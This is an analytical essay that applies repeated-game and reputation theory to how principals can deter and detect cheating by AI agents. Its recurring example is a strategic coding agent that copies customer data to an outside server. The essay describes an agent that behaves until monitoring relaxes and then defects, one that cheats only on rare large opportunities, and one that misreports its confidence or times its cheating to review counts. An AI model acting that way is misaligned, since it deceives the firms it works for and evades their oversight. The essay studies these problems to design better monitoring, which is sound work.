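# Limits of Trust-Building Through Repeated Interaction When an AI Can Cheat Only Rarely

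## What repeated dealings with an AI are supposed to achieve

People who delegate work to an AI system usually give it one task after another, and as the tasks go well they tend to trust it more and check it less. Economists and game theorists have long studied how trust grows this way, mostly in dealings between people or firms, such as a buyer and a seller or a lender and a borrower. They call the party that delegates the work the principal and the party that does it the agent, and these terms also fit a person or company that uses an AI system. Suppose such a system has done several thousand tasks and nobody has detected it cheating, that is, serving an aim of its own at the principal's expense. What the principal can conclude from this record depends less on the number of tasks than on how likely she was to notice any cheating and what the agent stood to lose by it.

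Many users already act on a good record. New users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, let it run without approving its individual steps in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of Anthropic's usage data. The experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so they have partly changed how they check rather than stopped checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in monitoring. A player who trusts a partner saves some of the time and effort of checking, whether or not the trust is warranted.

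### Learning and deterrence

Repeated dealings could justify trust in an AI in two ways. One is learning, because the record reveals what kind of agent the principal has. The other is deterrence, because the prospect of future work gives even a misaligned agent a reason to behave now. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, similarly distinguishes expecting an agent "to do something" from believing it "to be something". His example of deterrence is a seller whose goods buyers cannot judge before they pay. A seller who skimps on quality collects the price once, but loses all later sales if buyers respond by staying away. This deterrent doesn't require buyers to learn anything about the seller's character. In the learning case, a buyer who does not know whether the seller is a good one revises her opinion after each purchase. Cabral adds that many models contain both mechanisms,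 though one can usually tell which is the main one.

Deterring an agent from cheating can make it harder to learn whether the agent is aligned. For example, a principal may think her new agent is equally likely to be aligned, and never cheat, or misaligned, and cheat whenever it expects to gain by it over the whole relationship. If the contract is long and she checks often, a misaligned agent would lose by cheating, so it does every task honestly. After 1,000 tasks she has a clean record, but either kind of agent would have produced one, so the probability that hers is aligned is still 50%. If a misaligned agent instead had no reason to hold back and cheated on every task, with a one-in-ten chance of detection each time, it would have less than a one-in-30,000 chance of getting through even 100 tasks undetected. A clean record would then be close to proof of alignment.

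While the contract stays long and the checks stay frequent, a principal can reasonably care only about whether her agent behaves, not about its character. But if she takes the 1,000 clean tasks as a sign of good character and stops checking, she removes the incentive that produced them.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) considers a player who might be committed to good conduct or might only be calculating. It first examines the case where the other side's treatment of this player depends only on its current belief about which of the two it faces. If the calculating player were certain to behave in some period, nothing that happened in that period could change the belief. The other side would then treat the player the same way after a good result as after a bad one, so the calculating player would have no reason to behave after all. A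 principal can avoid this problem with a fixed rule, such as ending the relationship after any detected fault, whatever she then believes about the agent's character.

The same unravelling appears in a model of delegation to AI. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that reports its confidence about each task before the user decides whether to delegate it. A user who assumes the reports are honest attributes every failure to bad luck. A strategic agent can then claim high confidence on a task it expects to fail without harming its reputation for honesty. Honest reporting by every kind of agent is therefore not an equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone).

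### The basic terms

Game theorists call such dealings a repeated game, in which the same kind of decision comes up every period and the players can respond to what happened earlier. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values future payoffs. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, and a payoff of 1 two periods away is worth δ². A payoff of 1 in this and every later period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, which is 20 when δ is 0.95 and 100 when δ is 0.99.

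The discount factor δ also includes the risk that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason. In Perret and colleagues' model, each round leads to another with a fixed probability w, so a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. An agent that values future payoffs as much as present ones, but faces a 1% chance of replacement in every period, should therefore act as though δ were 0.99.

An agent's type is its fixed, hidden disposition. A commitment type always acts the same way regardless of incentives, and an aligned agent, in this sense, is a commitment type that never cheats. A strategic type cheats whenever it expects cheating to benefit it over the whole relationship. The agent's reputation is the probability the principal currently assigns to its being the type that never cheats. Using only two types is a simplification. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) describes agents who vary by degree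 in how burdensome they find each unit of effort, and therefore in how much they gain by letting the principal down.

Monitoring is imperfect when the principal sees only a noisy signal of what the agent did. The detection probability d is the chance that she notices an act of cheating, and the false-alarm probability f is the chance that she mistakes honest conduct for cheating. In one version of Cabral's seller model, a shoddy product always breaks and a well-made one occasionally does, so d = 1 and f is positive. Neither probability is meaningful without the other. A reviewer who rejects everything has d = f = 1, and one who rejects 3% of actions at random has d = f = 0.03. In both cases, a rejection carries no information about the agent.

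With AI systems, a low d may be the more pressing problem. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so detection became less likely as the run of harmless requests grew longer. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not guarding their own code, and people with more at stake might do better. But the dangerous command was in plain view, and an agent that meant to cheat would presumably try to hide it.

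In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user learns how well the agent performs only when she delegates a task to it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence and letting her do the task herself.

### What an AI could stand to lose

A human seller wants money and can wait for it. It is much less obvious what should count as payoff and patience in an AI system. The simplest candidate is continued deployment. The agent in *The Confidence Game* earns a fee only when the user delegates a task to it, and it tries to maximise its total fees. Arghal and colleagues point out that such a motive can arise without anyone designing it, since training on human feedback can produce manipulative and sycophantic behaviour.

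A misaligned AI might instead value deployment as a means to some other goal. For example, it might want access to a company's computers because of what it can do with them over time. Its patience would then depend on whether the goal can wait. If other copies of the system could carry on with the same goal, it might lose very little by being replaced.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, attributes an agent's patience to the software around the model. An agent that keeps its memory, accounts and record from one week to the next has a future that depends on its present conduct, while one that the principal replaces or resets has a discount factor of 0. Su claims only that an agent behaves "as if" it discounted the future, not that it cares about anything. The evidence for even this is thin. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, prompts about incentives had no detectable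 effect on the success rate. A policy that gave the models more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but more computing power would help even a system with no preferences. Most of Su's other results come from a simulation in which the agent's response to incentives was built in.

When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role, it followed the theory only in part. When its reputation was fragile, it began to exaggerate as its patience fell, which the theory predicted. But it changed its behavior at the same level of patience when its reputation was secure, where the theory predicted something else.

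Arguments about deterrence rely heavily on the assumption that an AI system has a payoff and a discount factor, which may be true of some systems and not others. Arguments about learning rely on it less, because a principal can estimate how often a system misbehaves without assuming that it wants anything.

### A running example

Suppose a software firm gives a coding agent one task per period. Staying deployed is worth v = 1 per period to the agent. In any period the agent can also cheat, for instance by copying customer data to an outside server, which adds a one-time gain of g = 5 to that period's 1. The firm detects the cheating with probability d. If it does, it withdraws by ending the delegation permanently, and the agent gets 0 from then on. Otherwise, work continues and the record stays clean, since a record is clean as long as no cheating has been detected, even if some occurred.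 In the simplest version, honest work never raises an alarm, so f = 0.

Payoffs are measured in periods of deployment, so cheating once is worth as much to the agent as five periods of work. A strategic agent holds back when the risk of losing future deployment outweighs that gain. The figures leave out the firm's loss from cheating, which could be far larger or far smaller than 5, and what the firm pays to use the agent. *Trust and Betrayals* includes such a payment in an otherwise similar situation, where a principal decides each period whether to pay a fixed sum to engage an agent whose effort she cannot see.

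### Three meanings of "rare"

To say that an agent cheats rarely can mean quite different things, and a clean record bears on each of them differently.

A long record is most useful against an agent that cheats at random at a low rate, say on one task in a hundred, whatever the task. A run of 1,000 tasks then contains about ten acts of cheating, each with its own chance of detection. Persistent slight carelessness counts as the same kind of cheating, since *Trust and Betrayals* shows that hidden effort of, say, 99% on every task is mathematically equivalent to full effort on 99% of tasks and none on the rest. Cripps and colleagues explain why a strategic agent might behave this way. Once the other side's opinion has settled, one small lapse barely changes it and does the agent almost no harm. But many such lapses add up, and in their model they eventually expose the agent.

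Repeated interaction is much less useful against an agent that cheats only when an unusual opportunity arises. In the running example, such an agent would pass up the usual gain of 5 but take a gain of 500, which comes along once in several thousand tasks. It does what an aligned agent would do on all the other tasks, so the principal learns nothing from them about how it would act on the exceptional one. Cabral describes a borrower in a comparable position, whose investments pay well in some periods and badly in others. The borrower is most tempted to run off with the loan in a bad period, so the lender's threat to cut off credit has to be strong enough for that period, however well it works on average. An AI's principal may also be unable to tell which past tasks, if any, gave the agent a real opportunity to cheat.

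Finally, the agent may cheat only once, for a gain so large that it no longer matters what the principal does afterwards, which leaves the principal no rate of cheating to estimate. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) raises this possibility as a problem for future work, describing a robot that picks safe but inefficient actions until its supervisor stops watching and then breaks her trust when the stakes are high. Perret and colleagues include a similar strategy, in which a player cooperates until the partner has seen enough to relax and then defects in every round. If the partner by then checks only one round in ten, this player can expect about ten rounds of gain before discovery, provided the game lasts that long. An agent that needs to cheat only once has a nine-in-ten chance of not being checked in that round.

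## When the prospect of future work deters cheating

Suppose the firm in the running example knows that its coding agent is strategic, an assumption the next section drops. The firm then has nothing to learn about the agent's character, and only deterrence can produce honest work. How much honest work the firm gets depends on how far ahead the agent looks and how well the firm's alarms distinguish cheating from honest work.

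### Withdrawal after a single alarm

An agent that always works honestly earns v per period, which is worth v/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats once and then returns to honest work, it gains g immediately. With probability d the firm notices and withdraws, and the agent loses all its pay from the next period on. That loss is worth δv/(1 − δ) today. Cheating once therefore doesn't pay as long as

g ≤ dδv/(1 − δ).

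We only need to check whether the agent can gain by cheating once. If the firm misses the cheating, the agent faces the same choice again with the same stakes, so an agent that cannot gain by cheating once also cannot gain by cheating on every task.

Solving for the discount factor gives δ ≥ g/(g + dv). Equivalently, the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − δ), must be at least 1 + g/(dv) periods. If δ reflects only the risk that the relationship ends, this horizon is the relationship's average length. With g = 5 and v = 1, the minimum horizon is 6 periods if the firm detects every act of cheating, 51 if it detects one in ten, and 501 if it detects one in a hundred.

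Deterrence can therefore work even when detection is rare, but it requires a longer horizon, roughly ten times longer for every tenfold fall in d. An agent that expects to do thousands of tasks can meet that requirement. The firm could also make deployment more valuable to the agent, since doubling v helps exactly as much as doubling d. But d must account for every way cheating could go undiscovered. If the firm audits one task in ten and an audit uncovers cheating only half the time, d is 0.05 and the agent needs a horizon of 101 periods.

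The condition also assumes that the agent never knows which task will be its last. An agent that knows the firm will replace it after the current task has no future work to lose, so it cheats. If both sides know the replacement date from the start, the firm won't delegate the last task, which makes the one before it the last, and so on until the firm delegates nothing. Making the date uncertain avoids this, even if the expected date stays the same.

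### What false alarms do to patience

So far honest work has never raised an alarm. Now suppose it does so with probability f in each period, and the firm withdraws after any alarm, since it cannot tell the false ones from the true ones. An honest agent keeps its place for another period with probability 1 − f, so the total value of its deployment falls from v/(1 − δ) to v/(1 − δ(1 − f)). Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from f to d, and only this increase deters the agent. The condition for honesty becomes

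g ≤ δ(d − f)v/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Without false alarms, a patient enough agent would pass up any gain from cheating, because the value of the future work it could lose grows without limit as δ approaches 1. With false alarms, the right-hand side approaches a finite limit, (d − f)v/f. If d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the limit is 4v, so this rule cannot deter a gain of 5v at any δ.

The reason is easiest to see for an agent that does not discount future rewards. If it always works honestly, it lasts 100 tasks on average before a false alarm ends the relationship, and it earns 100. If it cheats on every task, it lasts only 20 tasks on average but earns 6 on each, for a total of 120. The agent expects the relationship to end eventually either way, so it cheats because that earns more in total.

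An alarm can deter even a very patient agent only if it is more than 1 + g/v times as likely after cheating as after honest work. In the running example that ratio is 6. Making the alarm more sensitive tends to raise both d and f, which can lower the ratio even as the firm catches more cheating.

The table shows the largest gain from cheating at which withdrawal can still deter an agent with unlimited patience, and how long an agent's horizon must be for it to pass up a gain of 5.

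| Detection probability d | False-alarm probability f | Largest gain deterred at unlimited patience | Horizon needed for g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | no limit | 51 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 | 126 |
| 0.05 | 0 | no limit | 101 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 9 | 251 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | none is long enough |

At d = 0.05, even a 0.5% false-alarm rate makes the required horizon two and a half times as long, and at a 1% rate deterrence fails altogether.

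### Suspension instead of dismissal

Permanent withdrawal is also wasteful. A firm with f = 0.01 dismisses an honest agent after 100 tasks on average, even though in this model it knows the agent was honest. A milder rule would suspend the agent for a while and then reinstate it.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model of this kind, which describes a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each could gain by secretly producing more. No firm sees what the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls when someone overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. In equilibrium, the extra profit a firm would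 make by producing slightly more is balanced by the added risk of setting off a price war.

The coding agent's firm could similarly suspend the agent for n periods after every alarm. Suppose d = 0.1, f = 0.01 and δ = 0.999. A suspension of 134 periods is just long enough to deter the agent from cheating for a gain of 5. An honest agent works for about 100 periods between suspensions, so it is at work 43% of the time. If the firm could cut its false-alarm rate to 0.001, suspensions of 55 periods would be enough, and an honest agent would be at work about 95% of the time.

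The agent loses less from a suspension than from dismissal, however, so at any given δ a suspension deters a smaller gain. With d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, no suspension of any length would stop the agent from taking 5. When dismissal would deter more than necessary, suspension lets the firm make the punishment only as harsh as it needs to be.

In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms still punish a low price with a price war, because each expects the others to compete and would only lose by holding back its own output. Similarly, the delegating firm does best to give the agent no tasks during a suspension, because the agent would cheat on any task it received when no future reward depends on its conduct. If the firm forgave every alarm it believed to be false, the agent would have no reason to work honestly.

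Green and Porter note that the cartel's members do best to give up some profit in normal times, because a smaller temptation to cheat allows rarer or shorter price wars. A firm could likewise reduce the agent's temptation by limiting its access to customer data. If that halved the gain from cheating to 2.5, suspensions would last 40 periods instead of 134, and the agent would work 71% of the time, though perhaps on less useful tasks.

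A suspension costs both sides, since the agent loses its deployment and the firm loses the work. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains when players can avoid such waste. If the evidence shows which player probably cheated, the others can shift value from that player to themselves. If it shows only that someone probably cheated, they have to destroy value that everyone would have shared. With a single agent there is only one suspect, so the firm could in theory fine it instead of suspending it. A human contractor can pay a fine, but it isn't clear what a coding agent could give up that it values and the firm can use.

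### Judging many tasks together

The rules so far react to each alarm separately, but a single alarm is weak evidence when honest work also sets off alarms. A principal can do better by waiting for alarms to accumulate. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed strategies of this kind, called review strategies. After a fixed number of periods, the principal compares the total result with what honest effort should have produced, allowing a margin for bad luck. If the result falls short by more than that margin, a penalty phase follows, and then a new review begins. Radner showed that when both sides are patient enough, some equilibria have payoffs arbitrarily close to those of efficient conduct.

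In the earlier example with d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, withdrawal after one alarm failed at every δ. The firm has more reliable evidence if it counts alarms over 1,000 tasks and withdraws only if there are more than 20. An honest agent sets off 10 on average and has less than a 0.2% chance of failing this review. An agent that cheats on every task sets off about 50 and almost certainly fails.

The agent can now also choose to cheat on only some tasks. Each act of cheating adds only 0.04 alarms on average, and an honest agent has ten alarms to spare before it fails. If the agent has a horizon of 10,000 tasks, cannot see its own alarms and decides in advance how often to cheat, it does best to cheat on nearly 60 tasks in each review. That is far better for the firm than 1,000, but 60 acts could still do serious harm if each one copied the customer database to an outside server. With a horizon of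 100,000 tasks, the same agent would not cheat at all, because it would then lose more than 5 from even a small rise in the risk of failure.

The agent also benefits from knowing how many alarms it has set off. If it knows the count is only five with 50 tasks to go, it can cheat on all 50 with almost no risk of failing the review. So the firm has a reason to keep the count secret until the review ends. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, examined how much such secrecy can achieve. A principal who alone sees the signals and can commit to a rule has more options than one who has to react to public signals as they arrive. But under fairly general conditions, secret reviews don't change the rate at which the remaining inefficiency shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. They can still make a difference at any particular level of patience.

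Reviews have another drawback when the principal doesn't know δ. The agent in the example cheats on nearly 60 tasks or on none, depending on its horizon, and a firm is unlikely to know whether that horizon is 10,000 tasks or 100,000. Withdrawal without false alarms is easier to rely on, because honesty is the better choice at every δ above the threshold.

Cavounidis and colleagues studied this requirement in general, asking which equilibria remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once, so that nobody needs to know the exact one. If players observe each other's actions perfectly, a wide range of cooperative outcomes survives. If they all see the same noisy signal, the equilibria that rely on players choosing at random largely disappear, because a player randomises only when its options are worth exactly the same, and a small change in the discount factor makes them unequal.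 If each player sees only a private signal, independent of the others', then only constant defection survives in games like the prisoner's dilemma. This last result assumes that players cannot bind themselves, so it does not apply to a principal who commits to a rule beforehand and whose agent believes her.

### How much any rule could achieve

A principal who has tried withdrawal, suspension and reviews might wonder whether some cleverer rule would do better. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds for all of them:

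deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is the agent's average gain per period from departing from the expected conduct in some fixed way, such as cheating on every task. Detectability measures how strongly this departure would change the signals the principal sees. The payoff variance is the variance of the agent's per-period payoff when everyone behaves as expected. It must be positive because an agent that receives the same payoff whatever the signals show would lose nothing by deviating. The term δ/(1 − δ) is the agent's horizon minus one period.

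For detectability Sugaya and Wolitzky use the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For each possible signal, take the difference between its probability under honest work and under cheating, and divide by its probability under honest work. Then square the result and average over the signals that honest work produces. For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, this comes to

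(d − f)²/(f(1 − f)).

If d = f, detectability is 0. With d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, it is about 0.16. Doubling d would raise it to about 0.82, and halving f would raise it to about 0.41, so a twofold improvement in either rate more than doubles detectability.

To find the horizon that the bound requires, suppose that the agent never cheats and let s be the share of periods in which the firm has it at work, with later periods counting for less in line with δ. In the rest the firm withholds work and the agent earns 0. If the agent instead cheated on every task, it would gain 5 in each working period, or 5s on average. Detectability is likewise 0.16s, since the agent can cheat only when it has a task. A payoff that equals 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise has a variance of s(1 − s). Putting these into the bound and squaring both sides gives

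25s² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.16s × s(1 − s),

and therefore δ/(1 − δ) must be at least about 155/(1 − s). To keep the agent honestly at work half the time, the firm needs an agent with a horizon of about 310 periods. For 90% of the time the figure is about 1,550 periods, and for 99% about 15,500. A firm that wants to punish honest agents less often has less variation in payoffs with which to deter them, and only a longer horizon can make up for that.

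These figures are lower limits, and a rule that meets them exactly may not exist. But they show that the failure at d = 0.05 and f = 0.01 came from the rule of withdrawing after one alarm. The signal has enough information to deter a patient agent from cheating for a gain of 5, if the firm uses it well.

#### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with a single period. To deter cheating in that period, cheating must worsen the agent's expected future by enough to cancel the gain. This requires that cheating affect the signals and that the signals affect the agent's future. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic result about averages of products, implies that the future loss from cheating is at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of the agent's future value. If the signals are weak, the agent's future value must therefore vary widely to keep it honest.

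Such swings must then occur in every period in which the agent is tempted to cheat, and they add up. A swing in prospects is a change in the payoffs the agent expects later, so its actual payoffs must eventually vary enough to match. Because the agent discounts future payoffs, this variation must come fairly soon. Sugaya and Wolitzky track the variance from one period to the next and find that the total variance needed for the incentives cannot exceed the total variance in the payoffs. They then average the period-by-period sums to get the single inequality.

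Earlier bounds covered one point in the relationship at a time, and allowed the deterrable gain to grow in proportion to the horizon. The new bound allows it to grow only with the square root of the horizon, so deterring twice the gain takes roughly four times the horizon if detectability and payoff variance stay the same. The bounds differ because a principal can make the agent's whole future depend on one particular task, but cannot do so for every task at once, since a strong incentive at one moment means weaker incentives at others.

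For the same reason, the bound applies to averages over the whole relationship and does not determine what the agent will do on any particular task. It allows incentives to be very strong on a few tasks and weak on the rest. It also gives no assurance about tasks that offer an unusually large gain, so those need separate treatment.

The bound holds for any rule the principal adopts, as long as the agent responds in its own best interest. It holds even when the agent can't see the signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the bound for a version of the game in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and tells the players only what to do, and no other way of distributing the same information could support more cooperation.

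The bound assumes that every signal that can occur after cheating can also occur after honest work. Withdrawal without false alarms violates this assumption, because an alarm then proves guilt, which is why the deterrable gain could grow in proportion to the horizon under the first condition of this section. As f falls towards 0, detectability rises without limit and the bound restricts the deterrable gain less and less. With d still at 0.05, cutting f from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises detectability from 0.16 to about 25. Evidence that honest work almost never produces, such as a log entry of customer data being sent to an unknown server, can therefore deter cheating well even if the firm seldom obtains it.

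#### When cooperation is possible

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse, which shows that in some settings the bound is not much too generous. It applies when everyone sees the same signals and each player's conduct affects only its own part of them. Under these conditions, if detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than what they would get without a future. Cavounidis and colleagues call this signal structure very special but note that it fits principal-agent relationships, where only one side's conduct is hard to observe. Whether cooperation is possible thus depends mainly on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, which is detectability multiplied by the agent's horizon. Cooperation is impossible when this ratio is very small and possible when it is very large.

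The range in between can be wide. In a prisoner's dilemma where players act very frequently and full cooperation pays each of them 1, an average payoff of 0.9 requires a product of at least 2. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof that this payoff is attainable applies only when the product is about 339 or more. They attribute part of the gap to the generality of the bound, which does not use the details of this game.

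The converse also requires each signal's probability to be large compared with 1 − δ, which matters when alarms are rare. An agent can expect f/(1 − δ) false alarms over its horizon. At f = 0.01 and a horizon of 1,550 periods, that is about 15, so each alarm need only take away a modest part of the agent's future. If the agent could expect only one or two, each would have to carry a drastic penalty, and the waste from punishing honest agents could no longer stay small. The condition helps prove that cooperation is possible, but it isn't always necessary, as the rule with no false alarms shows.

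### Why faster interaction may not help

An AI agent can do in an hour what takes a person weeks, so a firm can give it far more tasks before the contract ends. This should give the agent a long horizon, which could help deter cheating. The effect depends on how the information from each task changes as the tasks become shorter.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that people often treat as one: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays before accumulated information is reported. If the players observe each other perfectly, all three have the same effect, since each makes the next period's payoff count for more today. With imperfect monitoring, their effects differ. A lower interest rate makes the players more patient without changing their information. Shorter periods also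 bring the future closer, but they leave less time for evidence to build up in each period, which can make cooperation harder.

The formula for detectability shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose a firm divides each period into 100 shorter ones while the agent's patience, measured in weeks or months, stays the same. The horizon then contains 100 times as many periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, in the two standard models of signals that arrive over time, detectability per period shrinks in proportion to the period's length, so here it falls to about a hundredth of its previous value. The product of horizon and detectability is unchanged, so the firm gains nothing.

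In one of these models, signals drift gradually, like a performance score with random ups and downs, and a firm can even lose by reacting too quickly. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, a bad reading over a full period might have a probability of 0.1 after honest work and 0.9 after cheating. If the firm instead takes a reading every hundredth of that period, the probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54. By withdrawing after the first bad reading, the firm could deter a patient agent from a gain worth up to eight periods of deployment with the slow readings, but only about a sixth of a much shorter period with the fast ones. The fast readings still contain useful evidence if the firm adds them up, as in Radner's reviews. A firm with a constant stream of noisy data on its agent may therefore deter it better by acting on a monthly total than by responding to every fluctuation.

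In the other model, signals arrive as separate events, such as alarms. As the periods shorten, true and false alarms both become rarer, but the ratio of d to f hardly changes, so withdrawing after one alarm is about as effective as before.

In practice, the firm's capacity for checking may be the tighter limit. Suppose its staff can audit 50 tasks a week, and an audit always uncovers cheating. The probability d of catching a given act of cheating is then 0.1 at 500 tasks a week and 0.01 at 5,000. If the agent values a week of deployment equally in both cases, the largest gain the firm can deter is about a tenth as large at the higher volume. Deterrence is therefore weaker unless the tasks are also smaller and offer correspondingly less to gain from cheating.

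Running many agents at once raises a similar problem. In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky consider large groups in which random noise affects each player's conduct separately. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity, the most information the signals can carry about what the players did. If the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. A single shared indicator, such as a weekly count of security incidents, therefore deters each agent less as the firm adds more agents.

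## What reputation reveals when the agent's type is hidden

Suppose the firm in the running example doesn't know what kind of agent it has. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is aligned and never cheats, and a 99% chance that it is strategic. Even this small chance gives a strategic agent a reason to behave well, since it can pass for an aligned one. In the standard theory, the firm eventually learns the agent's type as long as informative evidence keeps arriving and the type never changes. But this can take a very long time, and under some plausible changes to the assumptions the firm stays uncertain forever.

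### Why a strategic agent imitates an aligned one

A contract with a known end shows the effect most clearly. Suppose both sides know the agent will do at most 1,000 tasks. A firm that is certain its agent is strategic won't delegate any of them, since the contract unravels from the last task backwards, as described earlier.

Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) found that a little doubt about a player's type can stop this unravelling. Both pairs studied a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. Fighting a newcomer costs the store more than accommodating it, so a store known to be calculating never fights. But if competitors think the store might be the kind that always fights, a calculating store also fights early on, because each fight helps keep later competitors out. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) credit a joint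 paper by the same four economists with first making this point, for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The coding agent's incentives are similar. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the firm detects all cheating and never flags honest work, and the agent does not discount the future. As before, the agent gains 1 from a task and 5 more if it cheats. The firm delegates a task if it considers honest work at least as likely as cheating.

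A strategic agent cheats on the last task, so the firm delegates that task only if the agent's reputation is at least 50%. With two tasks left, a reputation of 25% is enough. A strategic agent then works honestly with probability one-third, which makes honest work 50% likely overall. If the task goes well, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the reputation from 25% to 50%, and the firm is just willing to delegate the last task. If the firm delegates it with probability 5/6, a strategic agent expects a total payoff of 6 whether it works honestly or cheats now, so it is willing to randomise.

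Each additional task remaining halves the reputation that the firm requires, so with seven tasks left it requires less than 1%. A strategic agent with a 1% reputation therefore works honestly on the first 993 tasks and may cheat only on the last seven. Cheating would still be confined to the last seven tasks if the contract had 100,000. But the firm learns nothing from the 993 honest tasks, so the agent's reputation is still 1% after them.

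A stricter firm risks being cheated over more of the final tasks, but the risk on each task is lower. If the firm delegates only when honest work is at least 99% likely, a strategic agent may cheat on any of the last 459 tasks, with a risk of about 1% on each.

### What a patient agent gains from its reputation

Most relationships have no known end, and most evidence is noisy. Cripps and colleagues use a simple game to show what a reputation is worth under these conditions. One agent serves a long series of principals, each of whom delegates a single task after seeing the reports on all earlier tasks. The payoffs, adapted to delegation, are as follows, with the agent's first.

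| | Principal trusts | Principal stays guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works honestly | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent always gains 1 by cheating. A principal prefers to trust the agent if honest work is at least 50% likely. With only one task, the agent would cheat, the principal would stay guarded, and each would get 1. An agent that could publicly bind itself to honest work would earn 2 per task, because principals would trust it.

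The report on a task is good with probability p = 0.9 after honest work and q = 0.5 after cheating. In the earlier notation, where an alarm is a bad report, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1. If principals know that the agent is strategic, the most that even a very patient agent can earn per task is

2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) = 1.75.

The missing 0.25 comes from false alarms. Cheating raises the chance of a bad report by 0.4, so a bad report must reduce the agent's future payoffs by 2.5 to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. An honest agent gets a bad report on one task in ten, so it loses 0.25 per task on average. Radner's reviews avoid most of this loss, but they work only if the principal looks beyond the present task.

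Fudenberg and Levine showed in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) that this ceiling disappears when principals are unsure of the agent's type. If they assign any positive probability to a type that always works honestly, a patient enough strategic agent earns nearly 2 or more in every equilibrium.

Mailath and Samuelson explain the reasoning with a similar game. Suppose that in some equilibrium a patient agent earned much less than it could by committing to honest work. Principals would then have to be guarded on many tasks, which makes sense only if they expect cheating. An agent that worked honestly every time would keep surprising them, and each surprise would raise its reputation until they trusted it. The agent can always follow this plan, so no equilibrium can leave it much worse off than the plan would.

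A strategic agent can earn more by imitating a partly honest type than a perfectly honest one. Suppose principals think the agent might be a type that works honestly on a random 51% of its tasks. They would trust that type too, and a patient strategic agent could earn close to 2.5 per task by imitating it. Principals who are willing to excuse some misconduct therefore give a strategic agent a more profitable type to copy.

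These guarantees concern the agent's payoff and do not protect the principals. Pei (2023) notes in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* that the standard model also has equilibria in which the agent seldom acts like the commitment type and the principals get no more than they could have secured for themselves.

### How long suspicion can last

The agent needs patience because suspicion takes time to overcome. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth, to set explicit limits on the agent's payoff.

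Let μ be the prior probability that the agent is aligned. Before each task, the principal forecasts the report by averaging what she would expect from each type. Her forecasts therefore give any sequence of reports a probability at least μ times as high as honest work would give it. With a prior of 1%, for example, she can underestimate the probability of a sequence by a factor of at most 100. The logarithm of that factor is never more than −ln(μ). If the agent in fact always works honestly, the average value of this logarithm equals the sum of the expected errors in her successive forecasts, so

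total expected prediction error ≤ −ln(μ),

no matter how many tasks the agent does.

With a prior of μ = 0.01, the principal's total error is at most 4.6 units, and halving the prior raises this limit by only 0.7. But the bound does not restrict when the errors occur. An error of 0.00001 per task could continue for about 460,000 tasks.

These units are not probabilities, and their meaning depends on how well the principal can monitor the agent. If she sees everything the agent does, an error of 0.00001 means she expects cheating with a probability of about 0.001%. With d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the same error means she expects it with a probability of about 1.1%, because such weak signals give her little reason to correct an unfounded suspicion.

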